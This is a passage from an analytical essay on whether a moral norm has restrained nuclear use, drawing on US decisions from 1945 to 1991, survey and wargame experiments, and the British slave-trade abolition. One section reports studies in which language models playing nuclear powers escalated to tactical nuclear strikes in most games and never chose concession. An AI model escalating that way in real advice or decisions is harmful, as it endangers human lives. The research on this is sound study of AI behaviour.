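| Gulf War | Conventional forces were enough; fear of the long-term consequences | A sense that Americans don't do such things; loss of the "moral high ground" |

Some of these entries could go in either column. Accusations of racism, for example, are moral judgements, but they could also cause the United States to lose allies.

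### Japan, 1945

In 1945 the burden of proof was on those who doubted that the United States should use the atomic bomb. In *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*, Stimson (1947) described the bomb as a way to shorten the war and recalled no responsible official ever suggesting that the country should not use it. The nearest thing to official dissent came from the under secretary of the navy, Bard (1945), who wrote in *Memorandum on the Use of S-1 Bomb* that he wanted to give Japan two or three days' warning, mainly because of America's position "as a great humanitarian nation". After the war, 80% of Americans surveyed approved of the bombings.

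Realists and constructivists would both expect the United States to use the bomb, realists because the gain looked large and Japan could not retaliate, and constructivists because no norm against this particular weapon had yet formed. Much older norms did prohibit killing civilians, but Tannenwald accepts that years of firebombing and brutal fighting had swept them aside, so established moral rules can evidently collapse in a desperate war.

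### Korea under Truman

North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. On 8 November, weeks before a Chinese offensive threatened the American-led forces with disaster, an official in the State Department's Far East bureau warned that atomic bombing might achieve the same military results as conventional bombing but would affect world opinion very differently. The official wrote that the bomb had "the status of a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning". This memo is useful evidence because it compares attacks with the same military results, so the difference in world opinion must come from how people regarded the weapon.

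On 30 November 1950 a reporter asked President Truman whether he was considering using the bomb. He replied that there had "always been active consideration of its use", then called it a terrible weapon that should not be used on innocent people (Truman Library, 1950). The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, hurried to Washington. *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)* (1950) records Truman's promise not to consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. When Attlee asked for this in writing, Truman said that writing it down would not make a man's word any better. American officials later insisted that Truman had corrected the promise, and asked the British to delete it from their minutes. The Americans' briefing paper had recommended stressing the desire not to use the bomb while making no commitment. They would have had little reason to protect their freedom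 to order a nuclear attack if they had considered it unthinkable.

Allied governments also mixed the two kinds of reason. The Canadian Department of External Affairs' *Korea and the Atomic Bomb* (1950) warned that the public saw the bomb as more than a weapon and that using it could threaten alliances. It also objected to wasting the "ultimate strategic weapon in an area of secondary importance".

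The best test of Truman's restraint was probably a large dam on the Yalu River, on the Chinese border. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, flew to Korea and dropped America's largest conventional bomb on it, which left only a small scar. He reported that only nuclear weapons could destroy the dam. Dean Rusk, then an assistant secretary of state, recalled that "Truman refused." Rusk's remark doesn't explain why, and Truman may have refused because an atomic explosion on China's border could have widened the war.

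Truman's own recollection doesn't settle whether the killing or the risk of escalation held him back. He said both that he could not bring himself to "order the slaughter of 25,000,000" and that he could not give the order for a third world war.

People also give different reasons to different listeners. The Department of State's *Memorandum of the Substance of Discussion* from a March 1953 meeting with the Joint Chiefs records Paul Nitze, a senior State Department planner, as saying there was "no unshakeable policy barrier" to using atomic weapons. He told them that what mattered was whether the advantages outweighed the disadvantages. The next year he wrote to a friend that nuclear weapons were "offensive to all morality". A historian who had only the memorandum would conclude that he judged the weapons solely by their advantages and disadvantages. A historian could just as easily overestimate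 the role of morality by relying on memoirs written decades later, in which officials emphasise their moral qualms.

### Korea under Eisenhower

By 1953 the American stockpile had grown from 250 bombs to 1,187, so scarcity, one material reason for restraint, had mostly disappeared. The new president also did not want to treat the weapons as special.

At a meeting of the National Security Council (1953) on 11 February, Eisenhower suggested using tactical atomic weapons around Kaesong. The armistice talks had put this 28-square-mile area off limits to attack, and American commanders believed it was full of enemy troops. Dulles complained that the Soviet Union had succeeded in setting atomic weapons apart from all others, and wanted to "break down this false distinction". Eisenhower said that if the allies objected, the United States could ask them to send three or more divisions instead.

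On 31 March Eisenhower told the National Security Council that there were not many good tactical targets, but that atomic weapons would be worth the cost if they brought a substantial victory and moved the front north to the narrow waist of Korea. He and Dulles agreed that the "tabu" would somehow have to be destroyed. Dulles admitted that they could not use an atomic bomb because of world opinion at the time. In May Eisenhower told the Council that they had to consider the bomb "simply another weapon in our arsenal".

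These private complaints are probably the best evidence in any of the four cases that a norm existed and constrained leaders. But the same records also contain good evidence for realists. At the March meeting with the State Department, General J. Lawton Collins, the Army chief of staff, pointed out that the enemy was dug in along a 150-mile front. Recent tests had shown that well-dug-in men could survive close to an explosion. Collins thought Pusan and Inchon, the ports that supplied the American-led forces, were better atomic targets than anything the enemy offered. Nitze wondered whether the Soviet Union might retaliate in kind. So Korea was not entirely a case in which no one could retaliate. Tannenwald replies that Eisenhower and Dulles seemed far more worried about the taboo and public opinion than about Soviet retaliation. That is a fair reading of what the two men said, but some of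 their advisers were plainly worried about retaliation.

On 13 May Walter Bedell Smith, the acting secretary of state, told the National Security Council that NATO would probably fall to pieces temporarily if the United States extended the war beyond Korea, which the military thought would require atomic weapons. But he predicted that after a quick success many friends would "climb back on the victorious bandwagon". Eisenhower was less confident, because many Europeans thought a global war would be worse than surrendering to Communism. So some of the opposition he and Dulles faced came from people who were afraid of dying in a war between the superpowers.

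A week later the council approved a contingency plan for a major attack on China, including atomic weapons, if the armistice talks collapsed. Collins explained that American forces would first use mustard gas to drive Chinese soldiers out of their dugouts and then attack them with atomic weapons. The Chinese accepted terms within weeks, so nobody knows whether Eisenhower would have carried out the plan. Tannenwald argues that the taboo prevented a casual decision to use the bomb and gave other things time to happen. This seems right, but the norm was not yet a taboo in the strict sense, because leaders could still approve such a plan.

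The campaign to make nuclear weapons ordinary also failed. In 1956 Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, predicted that people everywhere would accept the use of nuclear weapons once they could get them. Two years later Eisenhower told Dulles that up to two-thirds of the world and half of American opinion opposed their policy. This is further evidence against the theory that norms follow power.

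### Vietnam

McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, later wrote that fear of a Soviet or Chinese nuclear reply had very little to do with why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam. Vietnam had suitable targets, including ports, bridges and airfields, and he thought nuclear strikes on them might have killed fewer people than the war as it was fought.

Johnson's advisers did worry about a wider war. In February 1965 George Ball, the under secretary of state, warned the president that using nuclear weapons against China would create strong pressure for the Soviet Union to get involved. He said it would also make the United States look willing to use them only against people who were not white. The Joint Chiefs generally thought escalation was less likely and advised that nuclear attacks would be much more likely than conventional ones to stop a Chinese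 offensive.

Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, said in November 1964 that he could not imagine a case in which he would consider using nuclear weapons. He later said he had privately advised both presidents he served never to use them first, and that they had agreed. This agreement contradicted official policy, which relied on the threat of first use to deter a Soviet attack on Europe. A government that wanted its threats to work had good reason to hide such a commitment, so it could not have been a display of virtue at the time.

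In 1965 Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, came close to running an experiment on the taboo when he described several imaginary weapons to State Department planners. One used a nuclear explosion above the battlefield to propel metal projectiles, so that the target would suffer only conventional effects. In another, the explosion would be in the United States. The planners rejected them all, and Cohen concluded that they objected to setting off a nuclear explosive in war whatever its effects. But they might have thought it was wrong or, like Schelling, wanted to preserve a line that everyone could recognise.

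Even studying nuclear use had become politically dangerous. During the siege of the American base at Khe Sanh in early 1968, General William Westmoreland set up a secret group to examine nuclear options. Washington closed it for fear of leaks, but rumours spread and caused a public outcry. Johnson also kept asking his generals whether they had enough conventional forces to hold the base, so he evidently considered nuclear use possible.

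In 1969 Richard Nixon's aides planned a massive attack on North Vietnam called Duck Hook, and a separate secret study examined nuclear strikes on the railways from China. Nixon cancelled Duck Hook after huge protests that October. He suggests in his memoirs that the furor over escalating the war undermined the plan. The protesters opposed the whole war, so this is better evidence that public opinion restrained him than that a norm against using nuclear weapons did.

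### The JASON study

In 1967 four scientists from JASON, a group that advises the American government, examined whether nuclear weapons would help in Vietnam. In *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*, Dyson, Gomer and colleagues (1967) considered only military targets in the war zone and tried to avoid moral and political judgements. They put in a combined three months of work and called most of their conclusions tentative.

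The scientists found that the main difficulty was finding the enemy. In one exercise an observation plane flew eight times over 35 targets, including an infantry company and a missile site, and spotted none of them. Nuclear weapons could block forest trails by knocking trees across them, but "a tree can only be blown down once", and the scientists guessed that 50,000 men could reopen a substantial fraction of the trails in a month or two. The estimate of 3,000 weapons a year for bombing North Vietnam is based on one nuclear weapon doing the work of about 12 conventional sorties. Bridges, airfields and missile sites were better targets.

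The study also found that American forces were extremely vulnerable. They were concentrated in 14 bases, and small enemy units could approach almost all of these on foot. If the Soviet Union supplied guerrillas with about 100 ten-kiloton weapons, a coordinated attack could essentially destroy American fighting power in Vietnam. A nuclear reply was therefore possible even though North Vietnam had no nuclear weapons of its own.

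The scientists put morality aside and still found that nuclear use would be a mistake, which is very strong evidence for the realist claim that self-interest alone was enough. But the study appeared after McNamara and Cohen's audience had rejected nuclear weapons, so it can't have been their reason. Dyson and colleagues also note that experts and the public already agreed that nuclear use was not worth the political damage, usually by intuition rather than detailed analysis. This resembles a taboo, although people can sometimes intuit correctly that a weapon is useless.

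The political damage also depended partly on a norm. The scientists expected most Asian governments to condemn the United States, and thought Japan might abandon its treaty obligations. They treated the nuclear threshold as politically important "however rational or irrational" the distinction might be. Even an analyst who leaves out moral judgements must therefore account for the effects of other people's moral judgements.

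### The Gulf War

The Gulf War is weaker evidence than Vietnam because the American-led coalition didn't need nuclear weapons to win. But American leaders didn't know beforehand how easy victory would be. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and officials feared heavy casualties, especially if Iraq used chemical weapons.

In October 1990 Dick Cheney, the secretary of defence, asked about nuclear options. General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, recalled answering, "Let's not even think about nukes." Planners examined some options, but top political leaders never debated them. The lack of debate could reflect a taboo or confidence in conventional forces.

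President George H. W. Bush's private decision in December 1990 not to retaliate with nuclear or chemical weapons, even if Iraq used chemical ones, is more informative. His government still let Iraq worry that it might, a policy that Secretary of State James Baker called "calculated ambiguity". American leaders were more restrained in private than in public, the opposite of what one would expect if moral talk were only a cover. This is good evidence that the restraint was real, but it doesn't show that conscience produced it. An army planner who had followed the Joint Chiefs' discussions said that using a nuclear weapon would lose "the moral high ground", which helped hold the coalition together.

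### Is fear of a moral backlash evidence for the norm?

Eisenhower and Nixon seem not to have shared the norm, but they feared the reaction of people who did. Realists can fairly say that both were weighing consequences, since losing an ally or an election hurts a leader whatever the ally's or voters' reasons.

If Eisenhower held back because other people thought nuclear use was wrong, the norm affected his decision even though he disliked it. Similarly, a restaurant owner who would happily serve horse meat might leave it off the menu because he knows half his customers would walk out. He is protecting his profits, but his customers' views about eating horses are still part of the explanation.

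A feared backlash is therefore evidence that the norm has an effect, provided that the norm causes the backlash. The State Department memo of November 1950 suggests that the norm caused much of it, since the official expected atomic weapons to provoke a different reaction from conventional weapons even if the military results were the same. The allies' objections are harder to attribute to the norm. At Bermuda in December 1953, Winston Churchill predicted worldwide revulsion if the United States used atomic weapons first, but he also said that the British feared Soviet attacks on their cities. Eisenhower then told the National Security Council that in their last talk Churchill had seemed more concerned about preventing an announcement than about preventing the weapons' use.

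Public opinion can also push leaders towards using the bomb. In *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State for Public Affairs (Allen)* (1948), Allen warned that Americans might force a reluctant president to use atomic weapons because they would not accept casualties that a shorter war could have avoided. So a president who worries about public opinion is not necessarily worrying about a norm of restraint.

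Realists also have good reason to doubt that such restraint will always hold. A leader who fears only the backlash may accept it if the gain is large enough, as Smith thought the United States could, or try to avoid it through secrecy. Tannenwald sees little reason to think Nixon would have held back if he could have used nuclear weapons as secretly as he bombed Cambodia.

### How far the evidence goes

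Eisenhower's and Dulles's private complaints make it hard to argue that the norm had no effect. It is much less clear whether the norm was ever decisive, because leaders also had material reasons for every refusal to use the weapons.

Tannenwald finds that the burden of proof shifted steadily towards people who wanted to use nuclear weapons. But realists would expect growing reluctance from other changes alone. The Soviet Union had no bomb in 1945 and a huge arsenal by 1991, and American conventional weapons improved enormously. The United States was also fighting an all-out war in 1945, while in 1991 it had a large coalition against a weaker country. Comparing Eisenhower with Truman, or Nixon with Johnson, avoids some of this problem, since each pair faced the same war only a few years apart. Eisenhower and Nixon were personally more willing to use the bomb than their predecessors, but neither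 used it.

There are only three cases of non-use here, all from the United States. It is in some ways a hard case for the norm, because it relied heavily on nuclear weapons and resisted a ban on their use. But it is also a democracy, where protesters can frighten a president. Tannenwald acknowledges this may make it an easier case than a dictatorship, and suggests that some other governments may respect the taboo only as a concession to people who believe in it.

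Another limit is that American survival was not at stake in any of these wars. *How Durable is the Nuclear Weapons Taboo?* (Gibbons and Lieber, 2018) compares the nuclear norm with the twentieth-century norm against strategic bombing and concludes that the nuclear norm is much more fragile than most analysts think. Several of the officials who most disliked nuclear weapons made exceptions for a greater emergency. General Matthew Ridgway, who commanded in Korea after Douglas MacArthur, called nuclear use "the ultimate in immorality" except in retaliation or to save the homeland. Rusk wrote that he would never have taken part in ordering a first strike, except possibly to stop a massive Soviet conventional attack on Western Europe.

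## Surveys, wargames and simulations of nuclear use

Every American president who decided against using nuclear weapons after 1945 had some material reason to do so, and historians can't rerun the decision without that reason. But researchers can write an imaginary crisis that leaves it out. They have asked ordinary citizens, officials and, more recently, AI systems what they would do in such crises.

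### Replaying Hiroshima in Iran

In a survey experiment, researchers give randomly chosen groups slightly different versions of a story. If the groups answer differently, the change in the story is probably the reason.

*Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) surveyed Americans about attacking al-Qaeda and varied how much better a nuclear weapon would work than a conventional one. Willingness to use the nuclear weapon rose dramatically when it was better at destroying the target. People with a strict taboo would have rejected it however well it worked, so this is good evidence that many Americans don't have one. They may still have a weaker norm that a large military advantage can outweigh.

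Four years later, Sagan and Valentino's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017) described a survey that gave Americans a modern version of the choice President Truman faced in 1945. The survey used a representative sample in July 2015, according to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017). In the story, Iran responds to American sanctions by attacking a US warship in the Persian Gulf, and Congress declares war. More than 10,000 American service members have already died, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. The president can send troops to Tehran and lose about 20,000 more American lives, or bomb an Iranian city in the hope of ending the war.

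CISAC's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, a summary from the Stanford centre where Sagan works, reports that 60% of respondents approved of a nuclear attack that would kill 100,000 civilians, and 60% still approved when the expected number of deaths was 2 million. In a version with a conventional bombing raid that would kill 100,000 civilians, 67% preferred the raid to an invasion. The first two figures measure approval and the third measures preference, so the seven-point gap is a poor measure of how much the nuclear weapon itself bothered people.

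Surprisingly, twenty times as many deaths made no difference. Sagan and Valentino think that the prospect of killing more people led respondents to look for a justification. A large majority of those who favoured the nuclear attack said the Iranian people were partly responsible because they had not overthrown their government. Support was higher among Republicans, older people and those who approved of the death penalty, and women were at least as willing as men. Sagan and Valentino conclude that public opinion is unlikely to seriously constrain a president in a major war.

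Polls about the original bombing are hard to reconcile with this. In August 1945, 85% of Americans approved of it, but by 2015 only 46% thought it had been right. War on the Rocks reports that when a poll offered a demonstration of the bomb as an alternative, 31.6% chose that and 28.5% supported dropping both bombs on cities. Sagan and Valentino reply that the polls about Japan did not make respondents choose between the lives of foreign civilians and American soldiers. But the demonstration poll suggests another explanation, that support for bombing a city depends on the alternatives offered.

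The political scientists Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reran the Iran survey in 2020. *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) describes the rerun's evidence for a nuclear taboo as mixed. Carpenter and Montgomery argued that the norm against killing civilians shapes people's reluctance to use nuclear weapons, and their work suggests that mentioning the law in a survey can change how many people support a strike. The original survey presented destroying a city as one of the president's ordinary options, which may have made it seem more acceptable. If Carpenter and Montgomery are right about civilians, people should be less reluctant to use a nuclear weapon that would kill few of them, as a precise low-yield weapon might.

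*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports a series of online experiments, begun in 2019, that all vary the same Iran story. It concludes that people have no general approach to nuclear weapons in war, and that much depends on the context and the person. So we shouldn't treat the 60% who approved of a strike in one version of the story as the share of Americans who would support a nuclear strike in general.

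### Holding casualties and effectiveness constant

A nuclear weapon usually differs from a conventional one in several ways, so someone who rejects it may be objecting to the number of deaths rather than to its being nuclear. Allison and colleagues tried to separate these objections with a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of each option at random. In January 2023 they surveyed 1,046 American adults, recruited online to match the population by age, sex and ethnicity.

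In the survey's scenario, Japan is fighting China and Russia over resources in the East China Sea, and the United States is considering a strike on a Chinese or Russian munitions factory. The possible strikes varied in which of six types of weapon they used, whether they had a 65% or 95% chance of success, and whether they would kill "some", "many" or "a massive amount of" people. Each respondent rated 20 strikes, shown in ten pairs, and chose one from each pair. The table shows how changing one feature of a strike affected approval on a five-point scale.

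| Change to the strike | Effect on approval |
|---|---|
| Cyber instead of conventional | +0.06 (not statistically significant) |
| Cluster munitions instead of conventional | −0.24 |
| Chemical instead of conventional | −0.73 |
| Biological instead of conventional | −0.76 |
| Nuclear instead of conventional | −0.91 |
| 95% chance of success instead of 65% | +0.18 |
| "Many" deaths instead of "some" | −0.33 |
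| "A massive amount" of deaths instead of "some" | −0.57 |

Switching from a conventional to a nuclear weapon reduced approval about five times as much as the better chance of success increased it. When respondents had to choose between a nuclear strike with a high chance of success and a non-nuclear strike with a moderate one, they chose the non-nuclear strike 76% of the time. Allison and colleagues call casualties the strongest influence on support, and 71.4% of respondents said the number of deaths was very important, compared with 57.6% for the type of weapon. But switching from a conventional to a nuclear weapon changed approval ratings more than going from "some" deaths to "a massive amount" did.

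This is evidence that people care about the type of weapon for its own sake, but it is weaker than it looks because respondents may not have believed what the story said about deaths. Someone who reads that a nuclear strike would kill only "some" people may reasonably expect it to kill more. The results fit this explanation. The nuclear strike scored about 1.1 points lower than the conventional one when both would kill "some" people, and about 0.7 points lower when both would kill "a massive amount". The second gap is probably the better estimate of how much people object to nuclear weapons apart from the death toll, and it is still large.

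Realists could also attribute the gap to fear of retaliation, since China and Russia both have nuclear weapons. Allison and colleagues asked respondents whether China would respond with a significant counterattack. About 87% expected one after a conventional strike and about 88% after a chemical strike, although respondents liked the chemical strike much less. They were slightly more likely to expect a counterattack after a biological strike than after a nuclear one. The expected chance of retaliation therefore can't explain the ranking, but its expected severity might. The researchers did not ask how bad the counterattack would be, so a respondent could have expected China to answer a conventional strike with conventional missiles and a nuclear strike with nuclear ones.

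Support may have been lower in this experiment than in the earlier surveys because its respondents could choose among several kinds of weapon, the enemy could retaliate with nuclear weapons, and no American troops were about to die. The ranking of the most disliked weapons may not be stable. Allison and colleagues mention a 2023 study by Michal Smetana and others in which Americans objected more to chemical weapons than to nuclear ones, possibly because they associated chemical weapons with "rogue" states.

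### Arguments about precedent and morality

In 2025 Sagan and Valentino tested which kinds of argument against a nuclear strike persuade people who also hear the case for it, as voters in a real crisis would. CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* reports that most arguments had limited effects, which counter-arguments largely cancelled. The exception was the warning that American nuclear use could encourage others to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. This warning still reduced support for a strike after people had read the other side, while moral and legal arguments had much smaller effects.

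That supports Paul's view that people fear setting a precedent, and it matches what opponents of nuclear use said in the 2013 survey. But it is weaker evidence that morality doesn't matter. Sagan and Valentino acknowledge that an argument's effect depends partly on whether it tells people something they hadn't considered. Almost everyone already knows that a nuclear bomb kills innocent people, and people who object to that may have opposed the strike before reading anything.

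### Attitudes since the invasion of Ukraine

Most of these surveys predate Russia's threats to use nuclear weapons in its war against Ukraine. Researchers have since repeated several earlier experiments, surveying 13,200 people in the United States, Britain, France, Israel and India. They presented the work at a conference in June 2026, but the abstract, *Investigating the strength of the “nuclear taboo” after Russia’s invasion of Ukraine* (2026), gives no results.

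Smaller studies point in different directions. Onderco's *Hawks in the making?* surveyed the same group of Europeans in September 2020 and June 2022 and found that they had become much more hawkish and viewed nuclear deterrence more favourably. But a person can want nuclear weapons to deter Russia and still oppose using them. Peace Research Center Prague's *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too* reports Smetana and Onderco's finding that support in Russia for using nuclear weapons against NATO countries had stayed stable. The Arms Control Association's *What the Russian Public Thinks About the Use of Nuclear Weapons* reports that 71% of Russians opposed a nuclear strike on a military target in Ukraine and 64% opposed even a nuclear explosion as a demonstration. These figures are encouraging, though it is unclear how much Russia's leaders care about public opinion.

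### Whether officials follow the public

These surveys would be of little use for predicting what governments will do if officials ignored public opinion. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* describes a 2025 study in which Smetana and colleagues presented imaginary crises to British members of parliament and to American and British government employees, varying how much the public supported a nuclear strike.

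In a scenario where Iran had carried out a chemical attack, officials and parliamentarians who read that the public favoured a nuclear response were significantly more likely to support one and to expect their country to order it. In a scenario where North Korea had already used a nuclear weapon, public support influenced only the British officials. One possible explanation is that officials rely less on public opinion when they think the case for retaliation is already clear.

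The results support Tannenwald's argument that a leader who doesn't share a norm may still respect it because voters share it. They also mean that public opinion could push a leader to break a norm. If 60% of voters would approve of bombing an Iranian city, a president who thought it was wrong might face the kind of pressure that Allen warned of in 1948.

### Officials in wargames

During the Cold War, American officials often acted out crises in wargames, where teams played the governments involved and afterwards discussed their reasons for acting as they did. *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly 2018) uses declassified records of 26 games, held between 1958 and 1972, to examine why the players decided against nuclear attacks. The imaginary opponents included states with and without nuclear weapons.

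According to Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, players mentioned fear of retaliation or escalation in 12 games, the weapons' lack of military usefulness in nine and damage to America's reputation in eight. They gave ethical reasons in only three and worried about setting a precedent in only one. Retaliation was the only reason given in five games, and lack of military usefulness was the only reason in one. Ethics was never the only reason given, so we can't tell from the records whether ethics alone would have been enough to stop a strike.

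Realists can fairly claim this as their best evidence from any simulation. The players were often senior, and some, such as McGeorge Bundy, also advised presidents in real crises. They were discussing the kind of decision they might have to make, in games they expected to stay secret. If most of them had thought nuclear use was unthinkable, more of them would probably have said so.

The game DETEX was supposed to "maximize the attractiveness and minimize the risk" of using small nuclear weapons, but the players still couldn't see how nuclear bombing would deter further attacks. They may have been right, or they may have disliked the idea and found a practical objection to it, as Tannenwald suspects some officers did in Korea. Pauly classified their explanation as ambiguous. Ludvik would have classified it as a judgement that the weapons were useless, and he thinks about a quarter of all the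 classifications are debatable.

He also complains that the scenario descriptions are too short to tell whether restraint was surprising. One is described only as a "Poland crisis". If the Soviet Union was crushing a rebellion in Poland, as it had in Hungary in 1956, the United States would have had little reason to use nuclear weapons anyway.

The small number of moral remarks may also understate how much the players cared about morality. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) examines political wargames held in the 1950s at RAND, a research organisation that advised the American military. Many of the people there had fled from or lived through the Second World War, and few thought about nuclear war casually. Strategists who want their colleagues to take them seriously may learn to express a moral objection as a practical one. Paul Nitze seems to have done something like this, speaking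 to the Joint Chiefs about advantages and to a friend about morality.

Reputation isn't an entirely realist reason either, since damage to it may come from other people's norms against nuclear use. The eight games in which players mentioned reputation therefore make the evidence for a norm stronger than the three references to ethics might suggest.

Precedent came up in only one game, which is odd given how much it seems to matter to the public. Perhaps players in the early 1960s thought there was less to protect because the record of non-use was then less than 20 years old, as Schelling's theory would suggest.

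In similar games at Stanford in the 1960s, undergraduates were much less cautious than the officials. Ludvik concludes that we shouldn't assume surveys of the public represent the people who would make the decision.

### Language models in nuclear crises

Researchers have recently given the same kind of problem to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. For *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its intentions and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

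The models could choose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They saw a description of each action but no score for how extreme it was. The game sometimes simulated an accident by replacing a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and the model's opponent wasn't informed.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. Claude reached the tactical level in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model ever chose any of the eight available actions that involved conceding something or surrendering. The models mostly discussed nuclear weapons as tools for achieving their aims, without any sign of horror.

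All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but both times because an accident had made its choice more extreme. Accidents happened in 86% of the games, so the figures for tactical use may also include some strikes that no model chose.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, someone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in the games without a deadline would have greatly overestimated its restraint.

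In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) used a very different method and found far less nuclear use. They asked eight models to recommend what a real state should do in each of 151 situations written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. Changing the state and adding sentences to some of the situations produced 9,514 prompts, and each model answered every prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the escalation situations, the models could recommend doing nothing, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force.

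The eight models each recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of their escalation answers, and Claude never did. They recommended threatening nuclear use much more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model. On average, they recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, but in 10% when advising the United States. For three of the models, adding that the state's survival was in danger and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible raised the combined rate of threats and use by four to eight percentage points.

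The 95% and 2% figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of games and the second is a share of answers. Payne's games contained about 31 decisions each. If every decision had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 47% of games would include at least one. Reaching 95% would take a chance of about 9% per decision. Decisions in a game aren't independent, so this comparison is rough, but the real difference between the studies is probably several-fold rather than nearly fifty-fold.

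The rest of the difference probably comes from how the researchers set up the problem. Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so a change of model can't explain why its results differed. In Payne's games it played the leader of an invented country in a long contest that one side would win, while in the benchmark it played an adviser answering a single question about a real country.

The models' answers were also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked each escalation question five times, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43% of prompts. For 24% of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. It is hard to describe such a model as having either a taboo against nuclear threats or a considered judgement in favour of them.

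### What the models say about strategic reasoning

Payne's games might seem to test something historians can't, which is how leaders would act if they felt no horror at nuclear war. The models have extensive strategic knowledge but presumably feel no horror at the thought of a burning city. If they nearly always end up using nuclear weapons, horror may be what has stopped human leaders from doing so.

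But the models are not free of norms. They learned from human writing, which includes many condemnations of nuclear war as well as Cold War strategists' plans for fighting one. Their developers then trained them further to behave well. Payne suspects that this further training explains why GPT-5.2 was so restrained without a deadline, and why it tried to avoid population centres when it did use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues cite a study in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. One explanation is that the models pick up some of the attitudes of the people whose writing they learned from.

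A more serious problem is that the threat of retaliation didn't restrain the models much either. Their opponents always had nuclear weapons, so a self-interested government would have had a strong reason to hold back. Yet after a nuclear threat or strike, opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time. Payne suggests, and realists would agree, that human restraint may depend partly on fear, which he thinks strongly influenced Kennedy and Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis. But a model loses nothing when its capital is destroyed in a game. Payne's games may therefore have removed deterrence along with the taboo, in which case we can't use them to learn which matters more for human leaders.

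The simulations are better evidence on the narrower question of whether understanding a limit is enough to make an agent respect it. All three models treated the step from conventional to nuclear weapons as a special threshold, much as Schelling would expect, and then usually crossed it. The only threshold they mostly respected was the one between limited nuclear use and all-out nuclear war. In a game that rewards winning territory, a player can gain more by crossing a threshold than by respecting it.

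### Imaginary stakes

*Politically unthinkable* examines why nuclear use occurs in strategists' scenarios but not in practice, and argues that such scenarios should include the political difficulties of crossing the nuclear threshold. Payne's games have a similar weakness. He calls them deliberately artificial, and some of the instructions encouraged aggression. One scenario included the line "this opportunity may not come again", which Claude gave as a reason to press its advantage.

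It is harder to say which way imaginary stakes bias the answers. Sagan and Valentino argue that their survey probably understates support for nuclear use, because it can't reproduce the urgency and emotion of a real war. That may be true of anger at the enemy. But the survey also can't reproduce the experience of giving an order that will kill 2 million people, or of seeing the photographs afterwards, which might reduce support.

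People can be cautious even when their choices have no real consequences. The officials in Pauly's wargames knew that nobody would die, and they still mostly refused to use nuclear weapons. At least one of them thought the games were a good guide to how he would behave in a real crisis: during the Cuban missile crisis John McNaughton, a Pentagon official who had played in games designed by Schelling, remarked on how realistic they had been.

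None of these studies offered participants a real reward for breaking the norm. Respondents who rejected the nuclear strike on the munitions factory gave up only a better chance of destroying it in a hypothetical scenario. The experiments are fairly good evidence of how people rank weapons, but much weaker evidence of how large a real gain would have to be to change their minds.

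## Restraints that were kept or dropped when breaking them paid

Some governments have had the chance to break a norm for a large and lasting gain. In 1807 Britain outlawed its own slave trade, the largest in the Atlantic, and then spent sixty years trying to stop other countries' trade. If the trade was still profitable, this is a harder test of a norm than nuclear non-use, because Britain could have gained by returning to the trade in any of those years and no foreign power would have punished it.

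### Was the slave trade still worth having?

If the slave trade was already dying, Britain gave up very little by ending it, like a navy that spares fishing boats it has no use for. Eric Williams, a historian who later became prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, made this argument in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). According to a review essay in The New York Review of Books, Williams thought Britain's Caribbean colonies had been in irreversible decline since the American War of Independence. The soil was depleted, the planters were in debt, and a protected British market encouraged them to grow more sugar than they could sell. He admired the abolitionists' propaganda but thought economics had decided the matter: "overproduction in 1833 demanded emancipation."

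The American historian Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that Britain had damaged a healthy business. Trade between Britain and its West Indian colonies grew sharply from the early 1780s to the end of the century. The colonies' share of British overseas trade peaked in the early 1800s and began its long decline well after Parliament had cut off the supply of enslaved Africans.

Other figures support him. Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), report that British ships carried 52% of the Africans taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and that British colonies grew 55% of the world's sugar in 1805–06, with both shares rising. Britain had also just acquired Trinidad and Demerara, which had plenty of rich, uncultivated land but too few workers. The historian David Eltis, whose work is discussed in the same review essay, notes that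 the enslaved population of the newer sugar colonies fell by about 25% between 1807 and 1834. Without new captives from Africa, planters there could not take advantage of a growing world market.

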